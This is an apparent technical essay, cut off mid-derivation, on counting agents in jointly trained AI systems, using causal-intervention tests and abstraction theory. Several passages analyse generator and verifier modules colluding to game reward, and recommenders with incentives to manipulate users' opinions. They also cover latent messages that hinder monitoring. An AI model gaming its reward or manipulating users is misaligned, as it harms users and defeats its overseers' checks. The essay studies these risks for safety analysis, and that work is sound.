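# One agent or several: agent boundaries in jointly trained AI systems

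## What joint training is, and why the number of agents matters

Many AI systems consist of modules, parts that each have their own role, inputs and outputs, and sometimes their own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a game-playing program, one module chooses the moves and another estimates how well the game is going. In a robot controller, one module processes the camera images and the instruction, and another produces the motor commands. Developers often train the modules together, so that each module's updates depend on what the others currently do. This is called joint training. Anyone who later analyses the system's safety faces the awkward question of whether it contains one agent or several. An agent here is, roughly, a system whose behaviour adapts to changes in how its actions lead to some outcome, as if it pursued that outcome.

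### Losses, gradients and rewards

A neural network learns by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters changes the loss fastest, and training repeatedly takes a small step against it. With two modules in a row the arithmetic is still short. Let module A have parameters a and turn an input into a message u. Let module B have parameters b and turn u into an output v, and let L be a loss computed from v. The chain rule of calculus gives

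∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂v · ∂v/∂b

∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂v · ∂v/∂u · ∂u/∂a

The factor ∂v/∂u measures how B's output would change if A's message changed slightly. A gradient "flows" from B to A when the training procedure computes that factor and uses it to update A.

Reinforcement learning is used when nobody can supply the correct output. A program takes actions, its environment returns a reward (such as points in a game or a passed test), and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called the policy. Usually nobody can differentiate the environment, so the standard update, the policy gradient, works without a derivative of the reward. It multiplies the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability by a plain number, the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected.

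### The standard systems

Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, alongside a critic that predicts future reward. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, distinguish two uses of the critic. In some methods it supplies only a baseline, which is subtracted from the observed reward to make the policy gradient less noisy. Even a bad critic helps there, because a baseline does not bias the actor's update. In other methods, such as deterministic policy gradients, the critic takes the action as an input, and training moves the actor's parameters in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. A wrong critic can then trap the actor in a bad policy that never explores the alternatives, so the critic never gets the data that would correct it.

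A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a generator with a discriminator. In the original version, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced, the generator G turns random noise z into a sample such as an image, and the discriminator D outputs the probability that a sample came from the real data. Both appear in one expression, with x standing for a real example:

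V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it, in alternating steps. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's poor samples so confidently that V's second term barely responds to changes in G. So in practice the generator maximises log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point and gives a stronger gradient.

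Joint training of language models commonly pairs a generator, which writes an answer, with a verifier, which judges it. The verifier may be a separate model or the same model under a different prompt. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one four-billion-parameter model for both roles on programming problems. As generator, it receives a reward of 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise. As verifier, it scores two candidate programs at a time and receives reward only for scores within 0.2 of the true value (1 for a correct program, 0 for an incorrect one). The training objective is a weighted sum of the objectives for the two roles, J = J_Gen + λ·J_PairVerif. The training budget allows eight attempts per problem, four for writing programs and four for judging them.

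Planner and executor systems divide the work by time scale. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), a Manager outputs a goal, which is a direction in a learned space of states, and a Worker chooses each individual action. The Manager learns from the environment's reward alone which directions work best over the next ten steps. The Worker learns from that same reward plus a bonus for moving in the goal's direction. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a recent language-model counterpart, in which an orchestrator splits a task among subagents that work in parallel. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, so this is not joint training. The subagents run on fixed earlier checkpoints of the policy, and the developers treat their outputs as "environmental observations", which places the subagents outside the agent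 being trained. The Kimi Team chose this design because training everything together would have made it unclear which agent deserved credit for a result and made learning unstable.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several policies act in one environment, each using its own observations. The usual arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which a central critic has access to every policy's observations and actions during training, and each policy acts on its own afterwards. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists this arrangement among the concepts that research on training language-model teams borrows from older work. A variant called QMIX gives each agent its own value estimate, combines these into a team estimate through a small mixing network, and trains the agents' estimators and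 the mixing network on the error in the team estimate.

### Four kinds of coupling

"Gradients flow between the modules" is a common description of jointly trained systems. It can refer to four different arrangements, which have different implications for how many agents there are.

In data coupling, the modules affect each other only through the values they pass and the experience they generate. The standard example is the baseline critic, whose prediction enters the actor's update as a plain number. The actor affects the critic only by changing which situations come up. Teams of language models are mostly coupled this way by default, because text consists of discrete tokens and a gradient cannot pass through the choice of a token. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Communicate* that such messages create "optimization boundaries between agents".

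In pass-through coupling, the gradient passes through one module and updates only the other. A GAN generator never trains directly on real images. It learns "only with gradients flowing through the discriminator" (Goodfellow and colleagues). During the generator's step, the discriminator supplies the factor ∂v/∂u while its own parameters stay fixed; they change in a separate step, on a separate loss. An actor that follows the critic's value gradient learns the same way. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a language-model example, in which one model sends another its internal activations instead of text. To shorten the messages, the sender was trained on the receiver's errors, with the gradient passing through the whole receiver while its parameters stayed frozen.

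End-to-end coupling means that a single loss updates both modules, one through the other. QMIX works this way, as do many robot controllers. In these controllers, a large vision-language model, the backbone, processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller "action expert" uses the backbone's activations to produce continuous motor commands. In standard training, an error in the motor commands updates the expert and, through the expert, the backbone.

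When modules share parameters, a and b overlap, so an update made for one module changes the other even if they never exchange messages. Actors and critics often share their lower layers and have separate output heads. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the features that predict reward well differ somewhat from those that help to choose actions, and that if one loss dominates, the shared layers work poorly for the other module. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when the actor and critic have separate networks, they come to represent different information about the environment.

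In the extreme case, a single model is both generator and verifier, as in Singh and colleagues' work. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a separate, fixed verifier supplies the reward, the generator can gain reward only by producing more of what the verifier already scores highly. When the two share parameters, the same update can also make the verifier more lenient, and the training objective does not favor better answers over leniency.

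Real systems mix these types. In FeUdal Networks, no gradient passes from the Worker to the Manager, but the two share a perception module. Claims about gradient flow also need a close reading. Yu and colleagues replace text messages with continuous internal states so that gradients can pass between agents, and they prove a bound on how much the signal weakens. But their "agents" are one pretrained model under different prompts, and in their diagram of the method, training updates only a small adapter on the last agent. The bound may well hold, but it does not make the earlier stages separately trained senders.

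Modules can have a common reward in any of the four types, but the type doesn't determine whether they do. Several policies can collect one team reward while exchanging nothing but data. In the model of Singh and colleagues, the modules share every parameter but have two different rewards, one for writing correct programs and one for judging them accurately. So we need a further argument to conclude that modules with the same weights have the same goal, or that modules with a common reward are a single agent.

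### Stop-gradient

Developers can change the type of coupling with a single operation, the stop-gradient operator (sg). It leaves a value unchanged when the network runs, but the training procedure treats that value as a constant when it differentiates. *FineART* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, defines the operator as sg(x) = x and ∂sg(x)/∂x = 0. In the notation above, feeding B sg(u) instead of u leaves every output v unchanged, but the factor ∂v/∂u becomes zero, so the loss gradient no longer reaches A.

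Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this on the robot controllers just described. Their backbone and action expert interact only in the attention layers, where the expert looks up information that the backbone has computed, and they applied a stop-gradient to that information. The backbone needs another way to learn about robot actions, so they also trained it to predict the same actions as discrete tokens. They argue that the stop-gradient would make no sense without this second loss. Freezing the backbone did not work at all, because it had learned too little about robots in its original training.

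The version without the stop-gradient had trouble following written instructions to put household items into a drawer in scenes absent from the training data. The proposed explanation is that early gradients from the randomly initialised expert damage what the backbone has already learned. The evidence for the stop-gradient is mixed. On a table-clearing task with a single type of robot, the version without it also did well, and adding general image-and-text data to the training mix restored much of the language following even without the stop-gradient. An older recipe needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance, but it lacked both the token loss and the stop-gradient, so the difference cannot be attributed to the stop-gradient alone. The technique has lasted nonetheless, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, lists it as a refinement that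 applies across the main families of these models.

The stop-gradient operator bears on the question of agents because it makes the dependence between the modules one-way. Without it, one loss shapes both modules. With it, the expert still learns from whatever the backbone currently computes, but the backbone's updates do not depend on the expert. Strictly speaking, the two then train side by side rather than jointly. Driess and colleagues note that, since each loss now has its own set of parameters, they no longer need to tune a weight to balance one against the other. The operator does nothing when the network runs, so the deployed system has the same architecture either way, and an inspector who has only that architecture cannot tell which kind of coupling produced it.

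Vezhnevets and colleagues kept gradients from crossing between the Worker and the Manager for a different reason. They write that training the whole network end to end on the Worker's actions would make the Manager's goals meaningless, leaving them "just internal latent variables of the model". In their design, the goal has meaning because the Manager learns it separately, as a direction worth moving in.

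A stop-gradient is less effective at separating modules that share parameters. It can, for example, keep the critic's loss from changing the shared layers, but any update to those layers still changes both modules.

### Training time and deployment

Many of these modules are used only during training. The generator produces images without the discriminator, and a trained actor can act without the critic, so engineers commonly drop the critic. Some verifiers stay in use after training. In Singh and colleagues' system, the model writes perhaps sixteen candidate programs, compares them in pairs in a kind of tournament, and returns the winner.

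| System | Coupling | What each module learns from | What remains in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic, critic as baseline | Data; often shared lower layers | Actor: reward relative to the baseline. Critic: its prediction error | Actor |
| Actor-critic, value gradient | Pass-through | Actor: the critic's estimate for its action. Critic: its prediction error | Actor |
| GAN | Pass-through | Generator: the discriminator's output on its samples. Discriminator: its classification error | Generator |
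| Generator and verifier in one model | Shared parameters | Generator: tests passed. Verifier: accuracy of its scores | Both |
| Manager and Worker | Data, plus a shared perception module | Manager: environment reward. Worker: the same, plus a bonus for following goals | Both |
| Orchestrator with frozen subagents | Data, one way | Orchestrator: task success, plus temporary bonuses for starting and finishing subtasks. Subagents: nothing | Both |
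| Robot backbone and action expert | End-to-end; data, one way, after a stop-gradient | Expert: error in motor commands. Backbone: the same error or, after the stop, error in predicted tokens | Both |
| Several policies with a central critic | Data; often shared parameters | Policies: usually a team reward. Critic: its prediction error | Policies |

Deployment can also add modules that never trained with the rest. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the working unit as a model, its "harness", the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates the task. The harness is the surrounding software, which may include planners and verifiers. The number of modules can fall or rise between training and deployment, so anyone counting them has to specify which stage the count refers to.

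A role that nobody uses after training can still affect a model's performance, so counting only what runs at deployment would miss that effect. Singh and colleagues compared a model trained only to write programs with their own, which had also learned to judge. They tested both without verification. Their model solved more problems at the first attempt, by 8.7 percentage points on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and by just under 3 points on two versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

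### What the count changes

The field's terminology is a poor guide to how many agents a system contains. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a Manager and its Worker as one agent split into levels, although they learn from different rewards and no gradient passes between them. Yu and colleagues, as noted, refer to several agents even though there is one underlying model. Yet three parts of a safety analysis depend on how many agents there are.

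The number of agents matters most plainly for collusion. Singh and colleagues write that a carelessly trained generator and verifier "collude" to raise their reward, which assumes there are two agents. If the two count as one agent, the same training run shows a single model exploiting a flaw in its reward, with no partner to separate it from. Credit assignment, working out how much each module contributed to a result, arises between agents only if there are several. How the credit is divided can matter a good deal. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), three agents that bid for turns reached a mean reward of about 42 when their learned bids also divided the credit, and 31 when random numbers divided it. The count also affects monitoring. Someone who counts two agents will want to read the messages between them, but Du and colleagues compressed those messages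 to as few as eight steps of internal activations. Someone who counts one agent would not have expected readable text at that point and would watch the actions instead.

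## Finding agents by intervention: the actor-critic case

An experiment might settle how many agents a system contains, even though names such as "actor" and "agent" do not. An analyst could change what a module's actions lead to, let training run its course, and check whether the module now behaves differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a formal test on this idea. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had other consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits the definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not fit, because its size would be the same if the pipe were wider.

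Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues generally do not count a policy with frozen parameters as an agent, because it does not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They do count the training process as one, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on in the cold, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. The test therefore applies most naturally to systems in training, so "the actor" and "the critic" below mean each module together with the procedure that updates it.

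### Variables and their mechanisms

The test needs a causal model, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. Kenton and colleagues illustrate theirs with a mouse on an icy floor. The mouse decides to go left or right (D), ends up in the left or right square (X), and gets a utility (U) of 1 if the cheese is there and 0 if not. It slips into the square it didn't choose a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. Going right gives a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of cheese, and going left gives 0.3.

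D, X and U are object-level variables, which take a new value in every round. Each has a mechanism variable, the rule that determines its value from the variables that feed into it. X's mechanism is how slippery the floor is, U's is where the cheese tends to be, and D's is the mouse's policy.

An object-level intervention changes a value in a single round, for example by pushing the mouse to the left once, and the mouse cannot prepare for it. A mechanism intervention changes a rule for all rounds, so the mouse has time to learn it. Only mechanism interventions reveal whether a policy adapts. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, the mouse learns to go left, so the diagram gets an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. The mechanism of D also gets an arrow from the mechanism of X, because a mouse that slips more often than not does better to aim away from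 the cheese.

The ice matters to the mouse only because of the cheese, and a further experiment can show this. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. But it responds to the location of the cheese for its own sake, and Kenton and colleagues call an arrow of this sort a terminal edge. An arrow from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V, is terminal if it passes two checks:

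1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the analyst has cut W off from everything that W affects. W then matters in itself, and not for something further along.
2. The response disappears once the analyst cuts V off from everything that V affects. V then adapts because of what it can bring about, and not for some unrelated reason.

### From experiments to a diagram with agents

The first algorithm finds the arrows. For each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, it varies one while holding all variables outside the pair fixed, and checks whether the distribution of the other changes. It then applies the two checks to every arrow between mechanisms and labels the terminal edges.

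The second algorithm identifies the agents from that diagram. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge points into the variable's mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves it. A utility is a quantity that some decision serves. The algorithm then gives the same colour to all decisions and utilities that are linked by terminal edges, directly or through a chain of them, and counts each colour as one agent.

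Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram under five assumptions, some of which are strong. Every agent must choose optimally given what the others do, in every situation that could arise. The analyst must be able to set each mechanism to any function. The decisions and utilities of different agents must also form separate clusters, which fails for many jointly trained systems, as shown below. Under weaker conditions, the method still finds the real decisions but may add false ones.

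### Two agents with no apparent interest in the state

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to an actor-critic system that acts only once. The actor chooses an action A, which leads to a state S, and the state determines a reward R. The critic outputs Q, a list with one predicted reward for each possible action. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction matches the reward. The two modules thus have different objectives, like players in a game.

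If an analyst changes how actions lead to states while holding every other mechanism fixed, the critic's predictions change, because its utility, W, depends on the reward, which depends on the state. The actor's policy does not change, because its utility, Y, depends only on the chosen action and the critic's list. One terminal edge runs from the mechanism of Y to the actor's policy, and another runs from the mechanism of W to the critic's. No terminal edge links the two pairs, so the algorithm gives them different colours and the system has two agents.

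A problem arises when we ask what these agents have an incentive to do. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) had shown how to answer this using a diagram with a single agent and a single decision. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes these as the variables that the agent "wants" to influence. In the diagram, the variable must lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility. In one of their examples, a recommender system picks posts to get clicks. A path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions.

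In the actor-critic diagram, the paths do not pass through the state. The actor's action affects the state, which has no effect on Y. The critic's predictions affect Y and W, but not the state within a round. Considered separately, neither module seems to have an incentive to influence the state or the reward. Yet people train such systems to reach states with high reward, and the systems reach them when training works.

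The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in a 2019 private communication that Kenton and colleagues report. In his version, the diagram has one agent, the critic, and the actor is part of the environment. This diagram seems reasonable, but applying the standard analysis to it leads to the plainly wrong conclusion that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward. If a plausible diagram can lead to such an error, the method is an unreliable basis for safety claims.

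Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong. Their algorithms mark the actor's action as a decision, so the correct diagram has two agents and the single-agent analysis does not apply. They accept that it would have to be replaced by an incentive concept for several agents that captures the joint influence of the actor and critic. Their diagnosis of the modelling error is fair, but it does not answer the safety analyst's original question. The general theory had the same gap. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), on diagrams with several decision-makers, notes that incentive analysis had only covered one agent with one decision and leaves the extension to future work.

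Kenton and colleagues drew a second diagram, which leaves out the critic and shows a single agent that acts on the state to obtain the reward. The standard analysis of this diagram gives the expected answer. They describe the diagram as less detailed but still accurate, but they do not explain what justifies leaving out the critic.

### The same system in numbers

A small example shows how the two modules divide the work. Let the reward be 1 or 0, with a 0.9 probability of reward in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. An accurate critic then predicts

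Q(0) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Q(1) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

and the actor chooses action 1. Now change the world so that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8 and action 1 with probability 0.3. What happens next depends on the critic.

| Situation | Q(0) | Q(1) | Actor's choice | Actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original world | 0.26 | 0.66 | Action 1 | 0.66 |
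| Changed world, critic frozen | 0.26 | 0.66 | Action 1 | 0.34 |
| Changed world, critic relearns | 0.74 | 0.34 | Action 0 | 0.74 |

With the critic frozen, the actor keeps choosing action 1 although the reward has fallen by almost half. The actor's utility is the critic's outdated prediction, so it stays at 0.66. Once the critic relearns, the actor switches. When the first algorithm tests for an arrow from the state's mechanism to the actor's policy, it holds all other mechanisms fixed, which amounts to the frozen-critic experiment. It correctly finds no arrow. The actor responds to the world only through the critic, and an analysis that examines one module at a time cannot detect that.

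The puzzle also depends on how the two modules are coupled. In the methods where the critic supplies only a baseline, the actor's update includes the observed reward itself. Even with the baseline frozen at any value, an actor that still samples both actions will switch to action 0, because it now earns 0.74 on average and action 1 earns only 0.34. The test would then produce an arrow directly from the state's mechanism to the actor's policy, and an analysis of the actor alone would reveal the incentive to influence the state. The critic would still count as a second agent, but overlooking it would not hide that incentive.

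This may explain part of a disagreement about how many agents an actor-critic system contains. In a LessWrong critique of the post *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov modelled a textbook version of one-step actor-critic and concluded that it is best described as a single agent, with the critic's estimate as part of the mechanism behind the actor's decision. In the textbook algorithm, the observed reward enters the actor's update, so Leventov and Kenton's group were counting agents in slightly different systems.

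A similar problem appears in recommender systems, with higher stakes. To remove the incentive to manipulate users, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. In their diagram, no path runs from the recommendations through the user's changed opinions to the predicted clicks, so the design looks safe. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually train such a user model on past clicks. If people start to react differently to recommended content, the user model changes, and so does the recommender's policy. The user model therefore connects the policy to the world, as the critic does, but the original diagram doesn't show this connection. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis is trustworthy only when decisions are the only variables whose mechanisms respond to other mechanisms.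 It therefore can't be used directly on any system whose objective is a trained model, unless the analyst counts that model as a decision-maker too.

### When one agent is a valid description

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies the missing argument for dropping the critic. It takes a behavioural approach, in which a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what the group does. The paper makes this precise using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one.

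A valid abstraction starts with an alignment between the two models. Each coarse variable stands for one or more detailed variables, no detailed variable belongs to two coarse ones, and some detailed variables may have no counterpart. The abstraction also needs two translations, one from detailed values to coarse values and one from detailed mechanism interventions to coarse ones. The central requirement is consistency, which means that intervening in the detailed model and translating the result must give the same distribution of outcomes as translating the intervention and applying it in the coarse model. This must hold for every intervention that has a translation, and also when there is no intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues call the abstraction strong if, in addition, every possible coarse intervention corresponds to some detailed one.

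In the worked example, the detailed model contains the actor, the critic, the state, the reward and the two utilities. The coarse model has only an action, a state and a reward. After the change in the world described earlier, the critic in the detailed model updates its estimates to 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor picks action 0. In the coarse model, a single decision-maker calculates the expected rewards directly, gets the same two numbers, and also picks action 0.

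Proposition 17 of the paper establishes that this works for all possible values. The proof is mostly substitution. Write s₀ and s₁ for the probabilities that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and r₀ and r₁ for the probabilities of reward in the two states. The actor picks action 1 whenever Q(0) ≤ Q(1). Putting in the critic's formulas for Q turns this into

s₀r₁ + (1 − s₀)r₀ ≤ s₁r₁ + (1 − s₁)r₀

which is exactly the comparison that a reward-maximiser would make. So the coarse model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and its single decision-maker always gives a best response, with the reward as its utility. The path from action to reward now runs through the state, and the standard analysis finds an incentive to influence both. This answers Christiano's objection better than the original reply did, because it yields the incentive and also explains why both counts are correct. The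 system has two agents in the detailed model and one in the coarse model, and the coarse model's predictions agree with the detailed model's.

The two models agree only for certain interventions, though. The critic has no counterpart in the coarse model, so an intervention on the critic cannot be translated into that model, and the consistency requirement does not cover it. In the second row of the table, for example, the critic is frozen and the pair no longer behaves like a reward-maximiser, but the coarse model cannot represent why. An analyst can treat the system as one agent when predicting how it responds to a new environment, but needs the two-agent model when planning to freeze, replace or tamper with the critic.

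Conversely, Proposition 16 gives a condition under which a collective agent cannot appear. If none of the detailed mechanisms behind a coarse decision ever responds to any other mechanism, then in any strong abstraction the coarse decision does not adapt either, so there is no agent there except in a trivial sense. The proposition also requires that the coarse model not lump together different inputs to the decision, because otherwise a fixed module could seem to adapt. For example, suppose a module always outputs 1 for one signal and 0 for another, but the coarse model records both as "a signal". When the first signal becomes more common, the module appears to have changed its behaviour.

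This is a modest safety guarantee, since it amounts to the claim that a whole cannot adjust if none of its parts ever do. Every module adjusts during joint training, so the theorem's condition fails where the question is most pressing. The theorem can apply to a deployed system in which every module is frozen, and its result there agrees with Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about frozen policies. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example of such a theorem and list a fuller theory of when collective agency emerges as remaining work.

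### Measuring how close a group comes to one agent

Few groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated a case where the match can be better or worse. Five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world total. The detailed model computes an equilibrium among all the citizens. The coarse model treats each country as one agent, with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's.

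The simulation then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network learned to translate each change into a change in the countries' utility functions, so that the coarse model could predict the new pollution levels. The baseline always predicted the levels from before the change. The errors on 500 new changes, summed over the five countries, were as follows.

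| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle preference. Under the third rule, each country picks one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences.

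The percentages measure how well one stable goal predicts a group's behaviour, given a utility function that the modeller chose in advance. That is useful for prediction, but an analyst should not read 88.6% as the share of an agent that a country has become. Under the first rule, the citizens' utilities add up to a function of the assumed form, so each country is exactly one agent, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out. The remaining 5% is the network's estimation error. The median result is more informative, because nothing guaranteed in advance that a median voter's country would act like a single agent with a utility of that form. Under the random dictator, each country does behave like a single agent after the draw, with the winner's goals. The single-agent model fails there because the goals change from draw to draw and the network had no information about the draw.

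### Agents with a shared utility

Kenton and colleagues' second algorithm identifies agents by giving the same colour to all decisions that serve the same utility. They give the assistance game as a counterexample. In this model, a human acts on preferences that the robot does not know, and the robot tries to help by observing what the human does. Because the two have the same utility, the algorithm colours all their decisions alike and returns a single agent made up of the human and the robot.

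Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this error. The example breaks their assumption that different agents form separate clusters, so the theorem does not guarantee a correct answer. They suggest that a future version might distinguish the human from the robot by what each knows when it decides. The error is serious for a safety analyst because the central feature of an assistance game is that the robot lacks information the human has. If a diagram merges the two, the analyst cannot use it to ask whether the robot has misunderstood. The algorithm would also merge policies trained on a single team reward, whatever each policy can observe.

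Jørgensen and colleagues describe a case where merging two agents would also give wrong predictions. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. Each responds as well as it can to the other's current choice. If both start at 0, neither gains by changing alone, so they can stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Because the pair has a second equilibrium that the single agent would never choose, the single agent is not a valid abstraction of the pair. If each agent instead assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, both would choose 1, and the abstraction would be valid.

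The two players in this case have the same utility but do not form one agent at the coarser level, whereas the actor and critic do, despite having different utilities. Whether modules share a reward is therefore poor evidence of how many agents there are. The abstraction test is better here because it checks predictions about joint behaviour.

The colouring method can also miss an agent. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, the first agent's action affects the second agent's utility but not its own, and the second agent's action affects the first agent's utility. The first agent's policy can still influence its own utility indirectly, because the second agent adjusts its policy in response. But the theorem assumes that agents do not use this indirect influence, and the algorithm classifies the first agent's decision as an ordinary chance variable. Joint training makes it possible for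 an agent to influence how its partner will learn, so this gap is more worrying than the contrived example suggests. Kenton and colleagues leave open which systems learn to use such influence.

### Constant goals, and learning that goes wrong

A weakness of Jørgensen and colleagues' definition is that anything counts as an agent if its utility is constant, because any behaviour is then a best response. They acknowledge this, and note that such a description makes no false predictions but no informative ones either. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes rocks, but not a module that changes its behaviour for some unrelated reason, because that behaviour is also optimal under a constant utility. So the definition is informative only if the analyst specifies a goal under which the system could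 have behaved wrongly, such as the reward in the actor-critic case. Kenton and colleagues' terminal edges are a stricter test, because the response must disappear when the decision no longer has effects.

A more practical limit is that both sets of models describe equilibria, the points at which all the policies fit one another. Kenton and colleagues measure a mechanism after learning has converged. Jørgensen and colleagues say their models do not naturally support analysis of learning itself, and note that multi-agent reinforcement learning can cycle through strategies without settling.

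Using the earlier numbers, suppose that after the world changes, the actor always takes the action with the highest estimate and the critic updates only its estimate for the action taken. The estimate for action 1 falls from 0.66 to 0.34. The estimate for action 0 stays at its outdated 0.26, which is still lower, so the actor never tries action 0 and the critic never corrects its estimate to the 0.74 that action 0 now earns. Pfau and Vinyals described this trap.

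The trap is even an equilibrium under the utilities that Kenton and colleagues gave the two modules. W penalises the critic only for errors about the action taken, so a wrong estimate for the other action is not penalised. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the problem because their equations make the critic accurate about both actions, and Proposition 17 holds for that critic. A real critic comes close to this accuracy only if something makes the actor keep trying the alternatives, so whether an actor and a critic form one reward-maximising agent depends in part on how much the actor explores.

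### Who chooses the variables

Both methods start from a list of variables, and the list affects how many agents they find. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out only correctness makes it the utility. None of these descriptions is unreasonable. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that any attribution of agency is relative to the observer's frame.

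Ryan Carey, who had worked with Tom Everitt on the incentive analysis, also criticized the test in a comment on the forum summary *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022). He said the test works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms, but that a physical system does not come with this division. Someone has to decide what counts as a policy, and Carey doubted that such questions have right or wrong answers. Everitt, a co-author of the test, agreed that the method relies on the division, but replied that for a game played many times the division follows naturally from the object-level variables.

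Everitt's reply is fairly convincing for the modules of a training run, because training consists of many repeated rounds and the parameters are the obvious place to look for the policy. It is less convincing for a language model that changes its approach halfway through a task after reading an error message. An analyst could call this a change of policy or, equally, a fixed policy that takes error messages as input. Under the second description, the frozen model is not an agent.

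In the same discussion, Kenton expected that whether a system contains any agent would stay the same under coarser variables, but that the exact number of agents would not, and gave the actor-critic case as the example. Kenton had no results on this at the time, but Proposition 17 has since confirmed that the number changes in that case. The claims for the test have also narrowed. The original abstract describes an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. The later version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and Farquhar, 2024), describes one for discovering "the presence of agents", given a set of variables and under certain assumptions.

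Leventov had also doubted that the method was empirical, because there are many real mechanisms that nobody can intervene on. Everitt answered that its main value is conceptual, and that it helps to know which experiment would settle a question even when nobody can run it. Engineers can run such experiments on jointly trained modules by freezing a critic, altering a simulated environment, retraining the actor and comparing the policies. The main obstacle is the amount of training needed. Kenton estimated that the number of checks grows with the square of the number of variables, and for a trained system a single check can require two or more training runs.

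## Whether the modules minimise one loss or play a game

A second test uses the modules' update rules and needs no retraining. An analyst writes down how every module's parameters change in one training step and checks whether the changes together reduce a single function. If they do, the modules amount to one optimiser, at least in training. Otherwise, they are playing a game in the mathematical sense, where each module has its own loss that also depends on the other modules' parameters.

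### The Jacobian test

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, worked out the mathematics of such games for neural networks, and Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, extended it. Suppose one module has parameters x and loss ℓ₁, and another has parameters y and loss ℓ₂. Each follows the gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters. Stacking the two gradients gives one vector field:

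ξ = (∂ℓ₁/∂x, ∂ℓ₂/∂y)

Training repeatedly takes a small step against ξ. The Jacobian J is the matrix of ξ's derivatives. Written row by row, it is

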